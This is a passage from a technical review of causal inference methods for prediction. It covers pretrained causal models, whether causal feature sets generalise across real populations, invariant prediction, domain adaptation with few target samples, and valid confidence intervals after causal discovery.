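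The graph did not help with observational queries, even with 32 samples. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that causal direction does not affect the observational distribution. But a graph can still help with ordinary prediction in small samples by showing which inputs to ignore, as it did for Scherrer and colleagues' networks. A likely reason for the difference is that those networks started from random weights, while TabPFN-CFM had learned from its simulated training data how to handle irrelevant inputs.

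The two experiments also differ in how the value of the true graph changes with sample size. As the sample grew, Scherrer and colleagues' learned-graph model came to match the true-graph model, but TabPFN-CFM without the graph did not catch up with the version given the graph. On unfamiliar systems, the interventional gap between the two versions was 0.019 at 32 samples and 0.026 at 1,024, even though the model's own estimate of the graph improved substantially over that range. The chance that it gave a true edge a higher probability than a non-edge rose from 72% to 89%.

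The type of data probably explains this. Scherrer and colleagues' training sets included interventions, which can determine the direction of every edge. TabPFN-CFM receives only observational data, and hidden variables and Markov equivalence mean that some causal questions cannot be answered from such data at any sample size. With 32 samples, knowing the graph may also help little because the model has so little information about the mechanisms.

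Zhu and colleagues prove that the true graph cannot make predictions worse on average. Let p₀ be the exact prediction given the data alone and p_G the exact prediction given the data and the graph. The expected difference in log loss is

E[loss with graph] − E[loss without graph] = −E[ KL(p_G ‖ p₀) ] ≤ 0

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The gain is zero if learning the graph would not change the predicted outcome, for instance because the data have already identified the whole system. The proof concerns exact predictions, averaged over the systems that the simulator produces. A trained network only approximates those predictions, and a real dataset may be unlike anything from the simulator.

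Supplying the graph had mixed results on two real datasets. On Amazon sales data, the interventional error rose from 0.455 to 0.463 and the counterfactual error fell from 0.505 to 0.502. On law school admissions data, the interventional error fell from 0.904 to 0.896, but the counterfactual error rose from 0.124 to 0.145. These are weak tests of causal prediction in the real world, because the outcomes under the other treatment came from a causal model that used an established graph for each dataset, not from observation.

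### Whether a pretrained model needs a graph

In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the pretrained model TabPFN-CFM got most of the benefit of causal knowledge without being given a graph. One of their baselines, the S-learner, fits a single regression of the outcome on the treatment and all the other variables, then predicts the result of an intervention by changing the treatment value. This all-variables model does well at ordinary prediction. On familiar systems with 1,024 samples, its observational error was 0.430, slightly better than TabPFN-CFM's 0.433. Its interventional error was 0.797, compared with 0.578 for TabPFN-CFM without the graph and 0.551 with it. TabPFN-CFM without the graph therefore achieved 89% of the improvement over the S-learner that it achieved with the graph. On unfamiliar systems, it achieved 83%.

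The Amazon data show the S-learner's weakness more starkly. Its observational error there was 0.002 and its interventional error was 7.269.

Pretraining without a graph does not guarantee good results, though. Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, trained an earlier model of this type on a wide variety of simulated causal structures and found that it could estimate effects accurately without being given the graph. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar systems with 1,024 samples, Do-PFN had an interventional error of 0.966, worse than the S-learner's 0.888. On the Amazon data its error was 0.593, far better than the S-learner's. TabPFN-CFM is a larger network with a better training procedure and a broader simulator. Its error on the unfamiliar systems was 0.201 lower than Do-PFN's, almost eight times the improvement from adding the graph. For this kind of model, improving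 the training has so far mattered more than supplying the graph. The comparison with Do-PFN somewhat favours TabPFN-CFM, because its developers' simulator generated the test systems.

Better training cannot supply information that is missing from the data. *Use What You Know* (Reuter, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two variables, where Y is 0.25T plus Gaussian noise. Observational data cannot show which variable causes the other, as with the two Gaussian variables in the first section. A model trained on systems with both causal directions therefore returns an even mixture of two predictions, one where Y responds to an intervention on T and one where it does not. The mean of this mixture changes by 0.125 per unit of T, half the true effect. Once the user supplies the direction, the model predicts the right distribution.

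Few users know the whole graph, so Reuter and colleagues let them enter whatever they know about ancestors. For each pair of variables, the user can state that one is a direct or indirect cause of the other, state that it is not, or leave the relationship unspecified. Timing alone often lets users rule out many causes, because a later measurement cannot cause an earlier one. Reuter and colleagues report that even partial knowledge brought substantial improvements, and that with it their general model performed as well as specialised models trained on only one type of causal structure.

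A model that needs no graph still relies on the structural assumptions its developers build into the simulator. In *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks*, Danisman, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare several such models and find that they differ mainly in these assumptions. Do-PFN's simulator allows almost any structure. CausalPFN's simulator always makes the treatment depend only on observed variables, so the model's estimates are valid only when treatment and outcome have no hidden common causes. An explicit graph at least lets a reader see and dispute such an assumption.

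For these models, a graph adds information only if it comes from outside the data, such as from an expert, an experiment or the order of events. A model that treats a graph inferred from the same sample as certain also loses the information about which edges were doubtful. TabPFN-CFM's results show that this loss can be large. On unfamiliar systems with 1,024 samples, its direct predictions of ancestry ranked a true ancestor pair above a false one 90% of the time. When Zhu and colleagues sampled graphs from its separate edge probabilities and read the ancestors off those graphs, the figure fell to 69%.

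## When causal structure helps under shifts between real populations

The comparisons with the true graph used clean interventions on simulated systems. Real populations, such as the patients of two hospitals, usually differ in many variables at once, including unmeasured ones, and their true graph is unknown. On ordinary survey and hospital data, predictors that use every available feature have done at least as well as causal predictors, even though the argument for using causal predictors on real populations is that they limit the worst possible error.

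### The worst-case argument

Suppose the outcome is Y = f(parents of Y) + ε, where the noise ε has mean 0 and variance σ². This mechanism is the same in every population, but an intervention may set the features to any values at all. Now take an intervention that sets every feature at once, to the values x. The children of Y then carry no information about Y, so a predictor g has a mean squared error of

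σ² + (g(x) − f(parents of Y in x))²

The parent-only predictor f has an error of σ² whatever x is. Any predictor that differs from f at some x has a larger error there, so f has the smallest worst-case error. This is the minimax argument. (The theorem of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues in the first section makes a similar argument for any invariant set of features.)

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, point out that this holds only if the data include every parent of Y and the populations differ only through interventions on the features. Even then, the result only limits the worst-case error. If the shift is mild, a predictor that also uses the children of Y can do much better, as the break-even share of interventions showed for the chain.

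### Sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt tested how often these conditions hold in practice. They used 16 classification tasks on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with one or more training populations and a different test population. Three of the tasks are listed below.

| Task | Training population | Test population | Records | Features: all / arguably causal / causal |
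|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of at least $56,000 | Eight US census divisions | New England | 1,664,500 | 23 / 15 / 4 |
| Voting in a presidential election | Northeast, North Central and West | South | 8,280 | 54 / 36 / 8 |
| Diabetes diagnosis | White respondents | Other racial groups | 1,444,176 | 25 / 17 / 4 |

Nastl and Hardt sorted the features using published research and a medical practitioner's advice. They classed a feature as causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the feature. The arguably causal set added features that plausibly affect the outcome, including those that the outcome may affect in turn. For income, the causal features were age, sex, race and place of birth, and the arguably causal set added education, occupation and working hours, among others. They then trained about 42,000 models, including tree ensembles,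 neural networks and methods designed for shifts, and tuned them using only data from the training populations.

In all 16 tasks, the models with all features had the highest accuracy in both the training and test populations, within error bars. The size of the differences varied greatly across tasks. For income and voting, accuracy in the test population ranged from roughly 60% for a model that always predicts the more common answer to roughly 80% for a model with all features. For diabetes, these accuracies were about 82.5% and 83.5%, so the choice of features could make little difference.

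The causal features didn't make accuracy more stable either. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less between populations with all features than with the causal ones. It fell less with the causal features only for deaths in hospital, where the model using them simply predicted the more common outcome.

The causal set is a weak test of the theory because it leaves out obvious causes. For income, it omits education and occupation, which are some of the most important parents. The arguably causal set is a fairer stand-in for the full parent set, and its drop in accuracy was indistinguishable from that of all features in 15 of the 16 tasks. *When Shifts Happen* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, ICLR 2026) gives exact accuracies for the same three kinds of feature set.

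| Model | Features | Accuracy, training population | Accuracy, test population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | Arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | All | 85.2% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | Causal | 80.5% | 69.7% |
| Neural network | Arguably causal | 81.9% | 73.8% |
| Neural network | All | 83.6% | 73.3% |

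Most of the gain comes from adding the uncertain causes. The remaining features add 0.3 points for the trees in the test population and subtract 0.5 points for the neural network. Together, the two studies show no clear benefit from discarding non-causal features, but they provide much weaker evidence that keeping those features matters.

The results for features that the outcome causes are more surprising, since by the worst-case argument they should not be used. Five tasks had features that the outcome clearly causes, such as high blood pressure when the outcome is diabetes. Models using only these features did no better than a constant prediction in the training population, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the test population. Yet adding these features to the causal features improved accuracy in the test population in all five tasks.

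### Parents learned from the data

Nastl and Hardt also used algorithms to choose the parents. One was invariant causal prediction (ICP), which uses data from several environments. For every subset of the features, it tests whether the relationship between that subset and the outcome is the same in all environments. It returns only the features that belong to every subset that passes. If the outcome's mechanism is the same everywhere and no parents are hidden, the true parent set fails the test no more often than a chosen error rate. Whenever it passes, every feature ICP returns is a parent.

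In the chain X → Y → Z, suppose two environments differ only in the mean of X. This changes both the distribution of Y and the prediction of Y from Z, so the empty set and {Z} fail. The sets {X} and {X, Z} pass, and ICP returns X, the correct parent. But if the environments differ only in the mechanism of Z, the distribution of Y doesn't change, so the empty set passes and ICP returns nothing.

Six of the real tasks had data suitable for ICP. In four of them, no subset passed, which suggests that the outcome's mechanism or an unmeasured cause differed between the training populations, although an unsuitable regression model could also have made every subset fail. For voting, ICP found no causal predictors. For unemployment, it returned a person's relationship to the survey's reference person in the household and whether the person had worked the previous week. The second is an effect of unemployment,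 so at least one of ICP's assumptions must have failed.

The PC algorithm returned parents in 4 of the 14 tasks it could run on, and FCI did in one. For diabetes, both returned high blood pressure as a parent, though Nastl and Hardt class it as an effect. Models using parents from any of these algorithms were always less accurate than models using the arguably causal features. A newer algorithm, run on 1,000 records, identified being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment.

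This was a hard setting for PC and FCI. Nastl and Hardt sorted every continuous variable into five categories so that one independence test could handle all the data. Conditioning on a variable's category may not make two other variables independent, even if conditioning on its exact value would. PC also leaves some edges undirected, so it may identify no parents of the outcome even when it finds edges connected to it.

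Methods that learn invariant predictors directly did no better. One such method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), tries to transform the features so that the same classifier is best in every training population. In the eight tasks with enough training populations, neither IRM nor any of four related methods improved on ordinary models that used the arguably causal features. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) had already found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best specialised methods on seven datasets.

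Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*. To be the best predictor in every population, a model must at least be the best in every training population. Invariance is an additional requirement, and a few training populations are not enough to check it. A method that strongly enforces invariance may therefore fit the training populations worse without predicting better in other populations. Reddy and colleagues' results for IRM fit this account. In one comparison, IRM's accuracy was 67.7% in the training population and 65.5% in the test population, against 83.7% and 80.9% for an ordinary neural network.

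### Checks for misclassified features

Experts may have put some features in the wrong group, so Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models, most of them to check this. They removed the causal features one at a time, and separately added one feature at a time to the arguably causal set. They also drew 500 random subsets in each of 14 tasks. In all but one task, no reduced causal set or random subset was significantly more accurate in the test population than the full feature set. The random subsets show that the result doesn't depend on one doubtful classification, but they can't rule out a good set that nobody tried, since 23 features alone have about 8 million subsets.

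The exception was ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student will solve a problem at the first attempt. The training data came from about 700 schools and the test data from 10 others. Every subset that beat the full set left out the skill that the problem tested, such as rounding. That skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, so the exception doesn't favour causal predictors.

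Nastl and Hardt don't explain the exception, but they note that the mix of skills differs greatly between the training and test schools. A model can't learn how hard a skill is when very few problems in its training data test that skill, even if the mechanism is the same everywhere. Vuong and colleagues therefore assume that the training populations together cover every value of the causal factors. The minimax argument avoids this problem by assuming that the analyst knows the mechanism exactly.

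### Mild shifts and unmeasured causes

Nastl and Hardt consider their findings compatible with the theory, because they conclude that data like theirs rarely meet its assumptions. They think those who favour causal methods should provide real datasets on which the methods succeed. They add that social scientists seldom expect causal relationships to be universal. For example, smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but much less in California, so the mechanism behind an outcome may differ between populations.

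Mild shifts are another likely reason. Nastl and Hardt gradually increased the shift in simulations with causes, effects and merely correlated features. The causal features did best only when the shift was strong and affected only the outcome's effects. They also suggest that real populations may differ mainly in how common each combination of features is. If the outcome has the same distribution for each combination in both populations, the best predictor in one is also the best in the other, whether or not its features are causes.

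Unmeasured causes can produce the same pattern. Suppose Y = X + U + ε, where U is unobserved, and let W = U + noise be an observed feature that has no effect on Y. X, U and both noise terms are independent with variance 1. U has mean 0 in the training population and mean m in the test population. The mean squared errors are as follows.

| Prediction of Y | Training population | Test population |
|---|---|---|
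| From the observed parent, X | 2 | 2 + m² |
| From X and W | 1.5 | 1.5 + m²/4 |

The non-causal feature W lowers the error in both populations and makes the increase between them smaller. Nastl and Hardt found the same three advantages when they compared using all features with using only the causal ones. When they removed non-causal features one at a time, several of those whose removal reduced accuracy most were plausible substitutes for unmeasured conditions. Examples are state and year when predicting public health insurance, and marital status when predicting income.

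*When Shift Happens* (2025), an earlier version of the ICLR paper, attributes the success of all-variables models to hidden common causes of this kind. The decomposition that Reddy and colleagues use can be written as

I(X; Y) = I(X; Y | E) + I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | X)

X is the set of all features in the model, E is the population a case comes from, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The last term is the information the population adds about the outcome once the features are known. A feature that is a proxy for a hidden cause increases the first term on the right and reduces the last one. But the formula describes all the populations pooled together, so it doesn't guarantee that a model trained on some of them can use this information in another. The explanation is plausible for the 16 tasks, but nobody has measured the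 hidden causes in them.

### Which benchmarks can test the claim

Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, ask when accuracy in a new population shows that a model has learned causal features. They show that a benchmark tests this reliably when the non-causal correlations reverse or become much weaker in the new population. In such benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the training population are not consistently more accurate in the new one. A strong positive relationship between the two accuracies, known as "accuracy on the line", is therefore a sign that the benchmark can't separate causal from non-causal predictors.

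ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits with artificial colours, meets the condition. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) uses three versions of it. The colour matches the label in 90% of cases in the first version, 80% in the second and 10% in the third, so a model that relies on colour alone has the same accuracies. Adding a fourth version, in which the relationship is also reversed, brought the worst accuracy much closer to the typical one, because the model could then learn from the training data that colour is unreliable.

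This criticism limits what the 16 tasks can show about causal methods, but it doesn't support the practical claim. A benchmark chosen because it contains reversed correlations can test whether a method finds causal features, but it can't show how often such reversals happen, which an analyst with survey data needs to know. The all-variables models in the 16 tasks kept their advantage across regions, racial groups and types of insurance, so harmful reversals seem to be uncommon in such shifts.

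Nastl and Hardt point to two medical cases where causal knowledge may matter more. In one, hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below that of other patients. A model trained on these hospitals' records would rate patients with asthma as low-risk and suitable for treatment at home, where they would lose the care that protected them. This is a question of effect prediction, since the model's users want to change the treatment. In the other case, a hospital changed its record system in 2008, and models trained on the raw measurements became much less accurate, while models that used measurements grouped into clinical concepts remained accurate.

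### Using a few labelled cases from the new population

In the worst-case argument, the analyst knows nothing about the new population. Often a few labelled cases from it are available, and Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, study how to combine them with partial causal knowledge. The analyst has n_P cases from the source population P and a much smaller number, n_Q, from the target population Q. In this part, p is the number of features, excluding the outcome.

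If the analyst knows the graph and which mechanisms have shifted, and there are no hidden common causes, the best invariant set contains every feature except the outcome's shifted children and their descendants. With less knowledge, several sets are possible. The analyst can list the best invariant set for each graph in a Markov equivalence class and each combination of mechanisms that may have shifted, or keep every set that passes ICP's test, not just the features that all those sets share.

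Their main example has two causes and two symptoms of skin cancer:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + ε
X₃ = Y + noise
X₄ = Y + noise

All the noise terms have variance 1, as do X₁ and X₂. In the target population, X₁, X₂ and X₃ each shift upwards by t, and the mechanism of X₄ stays the same. The table gives the mean squared error in the target population for models fitted to unlimited source data.

| Features | Error | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
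|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 2 + t² | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Both parents | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both parents and X₄ | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All features | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |

The parent-only model is never the best of the four. It beats the all-variables model only when t is above 2.45, and adding the unshifted symptom to the parents always halves the error. If the source data come from two environments that differ only in X₁, ICP returns X₁ alone, which is the worst choice in the table at every t because it leaves out the other parent, X₂.

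To use the labelled target cases, Kostin and colleagues propose an algorithm that works as follows.

1. Fit one linear regression to the source data for each candidate set, including the set of all features. Split the target cases into two halves.
2. Fit a regression to the first half of the target cases alone. Keep only the candidates whose predictions are close to those of this target-only model, with an allowed mean squared difference of order p/n_Q. If no candidate is close enough, return the target-only model. This prevents the source data from making predictions much worse than they would be without it.
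3. Use the second half to combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average that gives more weight to those with smaller errors.
4. Reject every candidate whose predictions differ from the average by more than about log K/n_Q, where K is the number of candidates left. Then form a new average and repeat.
5. When no more candidates drop out, return the average. If all of them drop out at once, return the one closest to it.

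Averaging the candidates uses a small sample better than picking the one with the lowest error on the target cases. Picking one has a guaranteed accuracy of order √(log K/n_Q), while a suitable average achieves order log K/n_Q. With K = 512 candidates and n_Q = 60 target cases, these are about 0.32 and 0.10, ignoring constants.

With unlimited source data, Kostin and colleagues prove that the algorithm's excess error is, with high probability, at most

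min( C p/n_Q , ε + margin error )

Excess error is how much a predictor's error exceeds that of the best linear predictor for the target population. The best candidate has excess error ε, and C is a constant. A candidate's risk margin is how much its error exceeds the best candidate's, and the margin error is the largest margin that the algorithm can't detect. If ε is small and all other candidates have margins of at least order log K/n_Q, the margin error is zero and the algorithm does as well as the best candidate. A finite source sample adds a term of order √(p/n_P).

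No other method can do much better when the margin is smaller. Kostin and colleagues show that when two candidates are a margin Δ apart and there are fewer than about 1/Δ target cases, every method has, on some problems, an excess error of at least Δ/8 with some fixed probability. Any method that must choose between the two will sometimes choose the worse one, so causal knowledge can't reliably achieve the better candidate's accuracy, even with unlimited source data. But choosing the worse candidate adds only Δ to the error.

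Causal knowledge also becomes less necessary as target data accumulate. In the skin cancer example, the model with both parents and X₄ has an excess error of 1/6. An ordinary regression on target data alone would match that with roughly 15 cases. With more features, the target-only model needs more cases, so the source population can help more. The proof also requires n_Q to be at least of order p log p, however good the candidates are.

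### Large shifts make the choice easier

The risk margins depend on the size of the shift. For linear systems without hidden common causes, Kostin and colleagues prove that an additive shift of size t leaves the error of every invariant candidate unchanged and, apart from rare coincidences, raises the error of all the others by an amount of order t². About log K/t² target cases are then enough to reject the non-invariant candidates, if n_Q also meets the minimum the proof requires. A large shift doesn't help to choose among the invariant candidates. In the example, the errors of the two invariant models differ by 1/2 at every t.

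Simulations of the example agree with this. With small shifts, the algorithm chose the model with all features, and with large shifts it chose the one with both parents and X₄. It had the most trouble with medium shifts, where its error with four target cases exceeded that of the best invariant model. This excess was larger when there were more candidates, and using eight target cases removed much of it.

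Causal knowledge helped mainly at these medium shifts. When the shift was large, the algorithm found the right set even when the candidates were all 16 subsets of the features, a list that requires no causal knowledge. The bound depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm, so cutting 16 candidates to two reduces the required number of target cases by a factor of about four.

Kostin and colleagues also tested the algorithm on real data from a light tunnel, a physical device with lamps, polarisers and sensors, whose causal graph is known from its design. They took 10,000 measurements from each of three environments and predicted one sensor reading in a fourth, where an intervention had caused a strong shift. The regression on pooled source data had the largest error. Anchor regression, which protects against shifts of limited size, and a model with the features that ICP returned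 had the next largest errors. The new algorithm had a low error with few target cases, and with more it did better than picking the best candidate.

In a test on images from the same tunnel, the 21 candidates were models trained in different ways on different source environments. Picking the best of them did worse than using the target data alone, but the new algorithm did not.

A third test used the expression levels of ten genes in human cells. ICP rejected every set of features, so Kostin and colleagues used all 512 subsets of the nine predictors as candidates. Any gain would therefore come from selecting features carefully, not from causal knowledge. In both this test and the tunnel test with sensor readings, the target environment had a strong shift, which is where the theory predicts the largest gains. Kostin and colleagues set the algorithm's two constants by a rule of thumb that may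 not meet the conditions of the proof. The experiments support the algorithm under strong shifts, but it has not been tested on populations like those in the 16 tasks.

### Adapting to every shift requires a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, study an agent that is told how a system has shifted and then chooses how to act. The agent's regret is the difference between the best achievable expected reward and its own. Suppose the agent has low regret under every mixture of simple interventions on the system, and its actions don't affect the variables that determine the reward. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all such systems, the agent's choices are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of those variables. The reconstruction is exact when regret is zero, and its error grows in proportion to regret when regret is small.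 This result seems at first to conflict with the success of all-variables models.

A simple bet shows how the reconstruction works. An agent receives a reward of 1 for guessing a binary variable Y correctly, and we want to know the probability that Y = 1 under do(X = 1). We tell the agent that an experimenter will apply do(X = 1) with probability q and do(Y = 0) otherwise. The probability that Y = 1 is then q times the unknown probability, and the best guess changes from 0 to 1 when this product passes one half. If the agent switches its guess at q = 0.625, the unknown probability is 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. An agent with a regret of up to 0.05 might switch slightly early or late, so this estimate could be off by up to 0.04 in either direction. We can find the other effects by repeating this with other interventions.

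The 16 tasks did not hold models to this standard. Each model was a fixed predictor that was tested on one shift without a description of it, and many became much less accurate. The theorem also assumes that different shifts require different actions. If two populations differ only in how common each combination of features is, the same predictor can be the best in both, and a model can do well without causal knowledge.

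The theorem also does not imply that an agent with a causal model should predict from the parents alone. In the skin cancer example, an agent that knows the graph and learns that X₃ has shifted by t can subtract t from X₃ and then use all four features. Its error is 1/3 at every t, compared with 1 for the parent-only model.

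## Predicting when the graph stays uncertain

When the sample is small, several graphs often fit about equally well, and the analyst still has to make a prediction. In the earlier system with a common cause, C affects X and Y, X affects Y, and every coefficient and noise variance is 1. The true effect of X on Y is a slope of 1.0. A graph with the arrow between C and X reversed fits data collected without interventions equally well but gives a slope of 1.5.

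### Averaging over graphs

Bayesian model averaging makes a prediction from every graph and weights each by the graph's posterior probability, which is its probability given the data D:

p(y | do(X = x), D) = Σ_G p(G | D) p(y | do(X = x), G, D)

The sum is over graphs G, and the last factor is the prediction of a model with that graph, fitted to D. If two graphs are equally probable before seeing the data, the ratio of their posterior probabilities is roughly e raised to the difference between their BIC scores. If they are the only candidates, a difference of 0.5 gives them probabilities of 62% and 38%. Markov equivalent graphs usually have the same score, so the data don't change their relative probabilities. In the system above, any preference between 1.0 and 1.5 must come from outside these data.

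Suppose such knowledge gives the slope of 1.0 a probability of 0.7 and the slope of 1.5 a probability of 0.3. Predicting with the more likely graph gives an expected squared error of 0.3 × 0.5² = 0.075. Predicting with the average slope, 1.15, gives 0.7 × 0.15² + 0.3 × 0.35² = 0.0525, which is 30% lower. But no graph predicts a slope of 1.15, and someone who only wants to know whether the slope exceeds 1.2 should use the probability of 0.3 directly.

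These figures assume that the probabilities are correct. If the posterior assigns probability q to the slope of 1.0 when the correct probability is 0.7, the error of the average is 0.0525 + 0.25(q − 0.7)².

| Stated probability of slope 1.0 | Average slope | Error of the average | Error of the graph the posterior favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.15 | 0.0525 | 0.075 |
| 0.99 | 1.005 | 0.0735 | 0.075 |
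| 0.1 | 1.45 | 0.1425 | 0.175 |

An overconfident posterior loses nearly all the benefit of averaging, but here averaging never does worse than using the most probable graph alone. Overconfidence harms intervals more. With q = 0.99 and a large sample, a 95% interval contains 1.0 but not 1.5, so it misses the true slope about 30% of the time.

Wrong assumptions can make an analyst nearly certain of the wrong graph. The first section described two Gaussian models with the same joint distribution, one with X → Y and both noise variances equal to 1, the other with Y → X and noise variances of 2 and 1/2. If the second model is true and the analyst assumes equal variances, each sample adds on average ln 1.25 ≈ 0.22 to the log-odds for the wrong direction. After 100 samples, the odds in favor of the wrong direction are about five billion to one.

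Recent tests give little reason to trust the probabilities without checking them. In Olko and colleagues' experiments on ten-variable graphs, the Bayesian methods DiBS and BayesDAG made about as many errors as the best method that returns a single graph. That score averages errors over the posterior, so it can't distinguish a posterior spread over many graphs from one concentrated on wrong graphs. A calibration test on simulated systems can make this distinction by checking whether about 70% of the edges given a probability of 0.7 exist. The pretrained models from Zhu and colleagues and Reuter and colleagues implicitly average over causal structures. They did well without a graph, but their averages depend on how often each structure occurs in the simulator.

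### Reporting the range of possible effects

If the analyst has no basis for choosing probabilities, they can report every effect that the equivalence class allows. The IDA method, from *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data*, does this without listing every graph, by listing the possible parent sets of X and computing the effect after adjusting for each one. A possible parent set contains the known parents of X plus any subset of the variables joined to X by an undirected edge, as long as this creates no new collider at X. With m undirected edges at X there are at most 2^m sets, however large the rest of the graph is.

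In the common-cause system, every pair of variables has an edge, so the class contains all six orderings. X could have no parents, only C, only Y, or both, which gives slopes of 1.5, 1.0, 0 and 0 respectively. If the analyst knows that Y comes last, only 1.5 and 1.0 remain.

*Data-Driven Causal Effect Estimation Based on Graphical Causal Modelling* (2022), a survey, compares IDA's predictions with the changes in gene expression after experimenters knocked down a microRNA, a small molecule that regulates genes. Among the 100 genes with the largest predicted effects, IDA predicted the direction of change correctly for 95% with one microRNA and 94% with another. This is good evidence about the direction of effects, but it doesn't test their predicted sizes, and if most genes moved the same way, a method could score well by always guessing that direction.

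The range also leaves out sampling error. Zhao (2026), in *How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery?*, proves that one can include it by reporting the 95% intervals from every candidate parent set together. The true graph's interval is among them, so the collection contains the true effect at least 95% of the time. With 100 samples from the common-cause system, the two intervals are roughly 0.80 to 1.20 and 1.33 to 1.67. With 10,000 samples, they are 0.98 to 1.02 and 1.48 to 1.52. A single interval covering both would have to run from 0.98 to 1.52, and more data would never make it shorter than 0.5.

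This guarantee requires linear Gaussian data, an outcome that comes last, and a list of possible edges that includes every true edge. The list can miss a true edge if PC wrongly finds two variables independent.

Zhao also shows that some weak edges lengthen a single interval much more than others. Suppose W affects X, X and Z both affect Y, and Z is either a cause or an effect of X. With all other coefficients equal to 1, the effect of X on Y is 1 if Z causes X and 2 if X causes Z.

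- If the edge between X and Z is weak, with a coefficient of 0.1, the two candidate effects are 1 and 1.1. Choosing the wrong graph costs little.
- If the edge W → X is weak instead, the candidates are still 1 and 2, but the data barely distinguish them. The analyst has to see whether W and Z are correlated, which they are only if X affects Z. With a coefficient of 0.1 from W to X, that correlation is 0.07, and detecting it 80% of the time takes almost 1,600 samples.

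Until there is enough data to detect W → X, a valid interval must contain both 1 and 2. An analyst could easily dismiss this edge as irrelevant because W isn't on any path from X to Y.

### Choosing the graph and estimating the effect on the same data

Most analysts choose one graph, estimate the effect, and report an ordinary 95% interval as if they had known the graph in advance. *Valid Inference After Causal Discovery* (Gradu, Zrnic and colleagues, 2022) explains why this interval is wrong. A method keeps an edge because the association looked strong in the sample. Some of that strength is due to chance, and an effect estimated from the same sample includes the same chance error.

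The extreme case is a set of variables that are all independent. Ten variables form 45 pairs, and at n = 100 each pair has about a 3% chance of passing the BIC threshold, so the chance that at least one passes is about 77%. Any association that passes has an ordinary 95% interval that excludes zero, so the analyst will almost certainly report an effect that doesn't exist. At n = 10,000 the threshold is stricter, but the chance that at least one pair passes is still about 10%, twice the nominal 5%. Gradu and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran GES on independent variables 1,000 times for each setting. With five variables, the error rate exceeded 5% in small samples, and with ten it exceeded 5% even at n = 10,000.

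The problem remains when the effects are real. Zhao considers the four-variable system above when the edge between X and Z is about as small as its sampling error, which is the less harmful case. If the analyst keeps the graph whose independence test gives the larger p-value, the worst-case coverage of the 95% interval in large samples is at most 89%. If the analyst keeps one graph unless a test rejects it, worst-case coverage is at most 73%. In this setting, a valid interval must be, in the worst case, at least 1.27 times as long as the interval computed when the graph is known. One of Zhao's procedures achieves a ratio of about 1.42.

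Sample splitting is the simplest remedy. The analyst learns the graph from one half of the data and estimates the effect from the other half, which does not share the random noise that influenced the choice of edges. However, halving the sample makes intervals about 41% longer and the learned graph less accurate. For example, going from 1,000 samples to 500 lowers the chance that Fisher's test detects a partial correlation of 0.1 from 89% to 61%.

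Another correction keeps all the data and divides the 5% error rate by the number of candidate graphs. With five variables there are 29,281 graphs, and the interval becomes about 2.4 times as long.

Gradu and colleagues add random noise to the graph scores instead, so that the chosen graph depends less on the particular sample. A parameter ε controls the dependence, and the size of the noise is inversely proportional to ε. To keep the overall error rate at α, the analyst computes each interval at the stricter rate

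(α − γ) · exp(−nε²/2 − ε√(n ln(2/γ)/2))

where γ is any number between 0 and α. With n = 1,000, α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, setting ε to 0.01 makes intervals about 16% longer than usual. Setting it to 0.05 cuts the noise to a fifth and should give a better graph, but the intervals are then about 70% longer, worse than splitting the sample in half. In their experiments, noisy selection found better graphs than sample splitting as the number of variables grew.

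Neither splitting nor added noise corrects a wrong graph. Both give valid intervals for whatever quantity is estimated under the chosen graph. If that graph has X → C in the common-cause system, the quantity is 1.5, and a valid interval will shrink toward 1.5 as the sample grows.

Chang, Guo and Malinsky (2024), in *Post-selection inference for causal effects after causal discovery*, target the true effect instead. They rerun the discovery algorithm many times with random changes to the test statistics, screen the resulting graphs, and take the union of the confidence intervals from the graphs that remain. The union can therefore include the interval from a graph that PC narrowly missed. They prove that the union has the correct coverage in large samples. Zhao points out that this result holds for each fixed distribution, which is weaker than a guarantee over all edge strengths at a given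 sample size. It is also hard to work out how much longer the intervals become.

### Learning only the part of the graph that matters

Estimating one causal effect doesn't require the whole graph. *Local Causal Discovery for Statistically Efficient Causal Inference* (Schubert, Claassen and Magliacane, 2026) introduces LOAD, which looks for the optimal adjustment set for a single pair of variables. LOAD assumes faithfulness and no hidden common causes.

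1. Learn the parents, children and undirected neighbours of both variables, and use independence tests to determine whether one causes the other. For example, X cannot be a cause of Y if the two are independent given the known parents of X.
2. Check whether the equivalence class determines the effect. It does if every undirected neighbour of X is independent of Y given X and that neighbour's own known parents.
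3. Find every variable that X might affect, and set all of them aside except Y.
4. Learn the parents of Y among the remaining variables. Apart from X, they form the optimal adjustment set.

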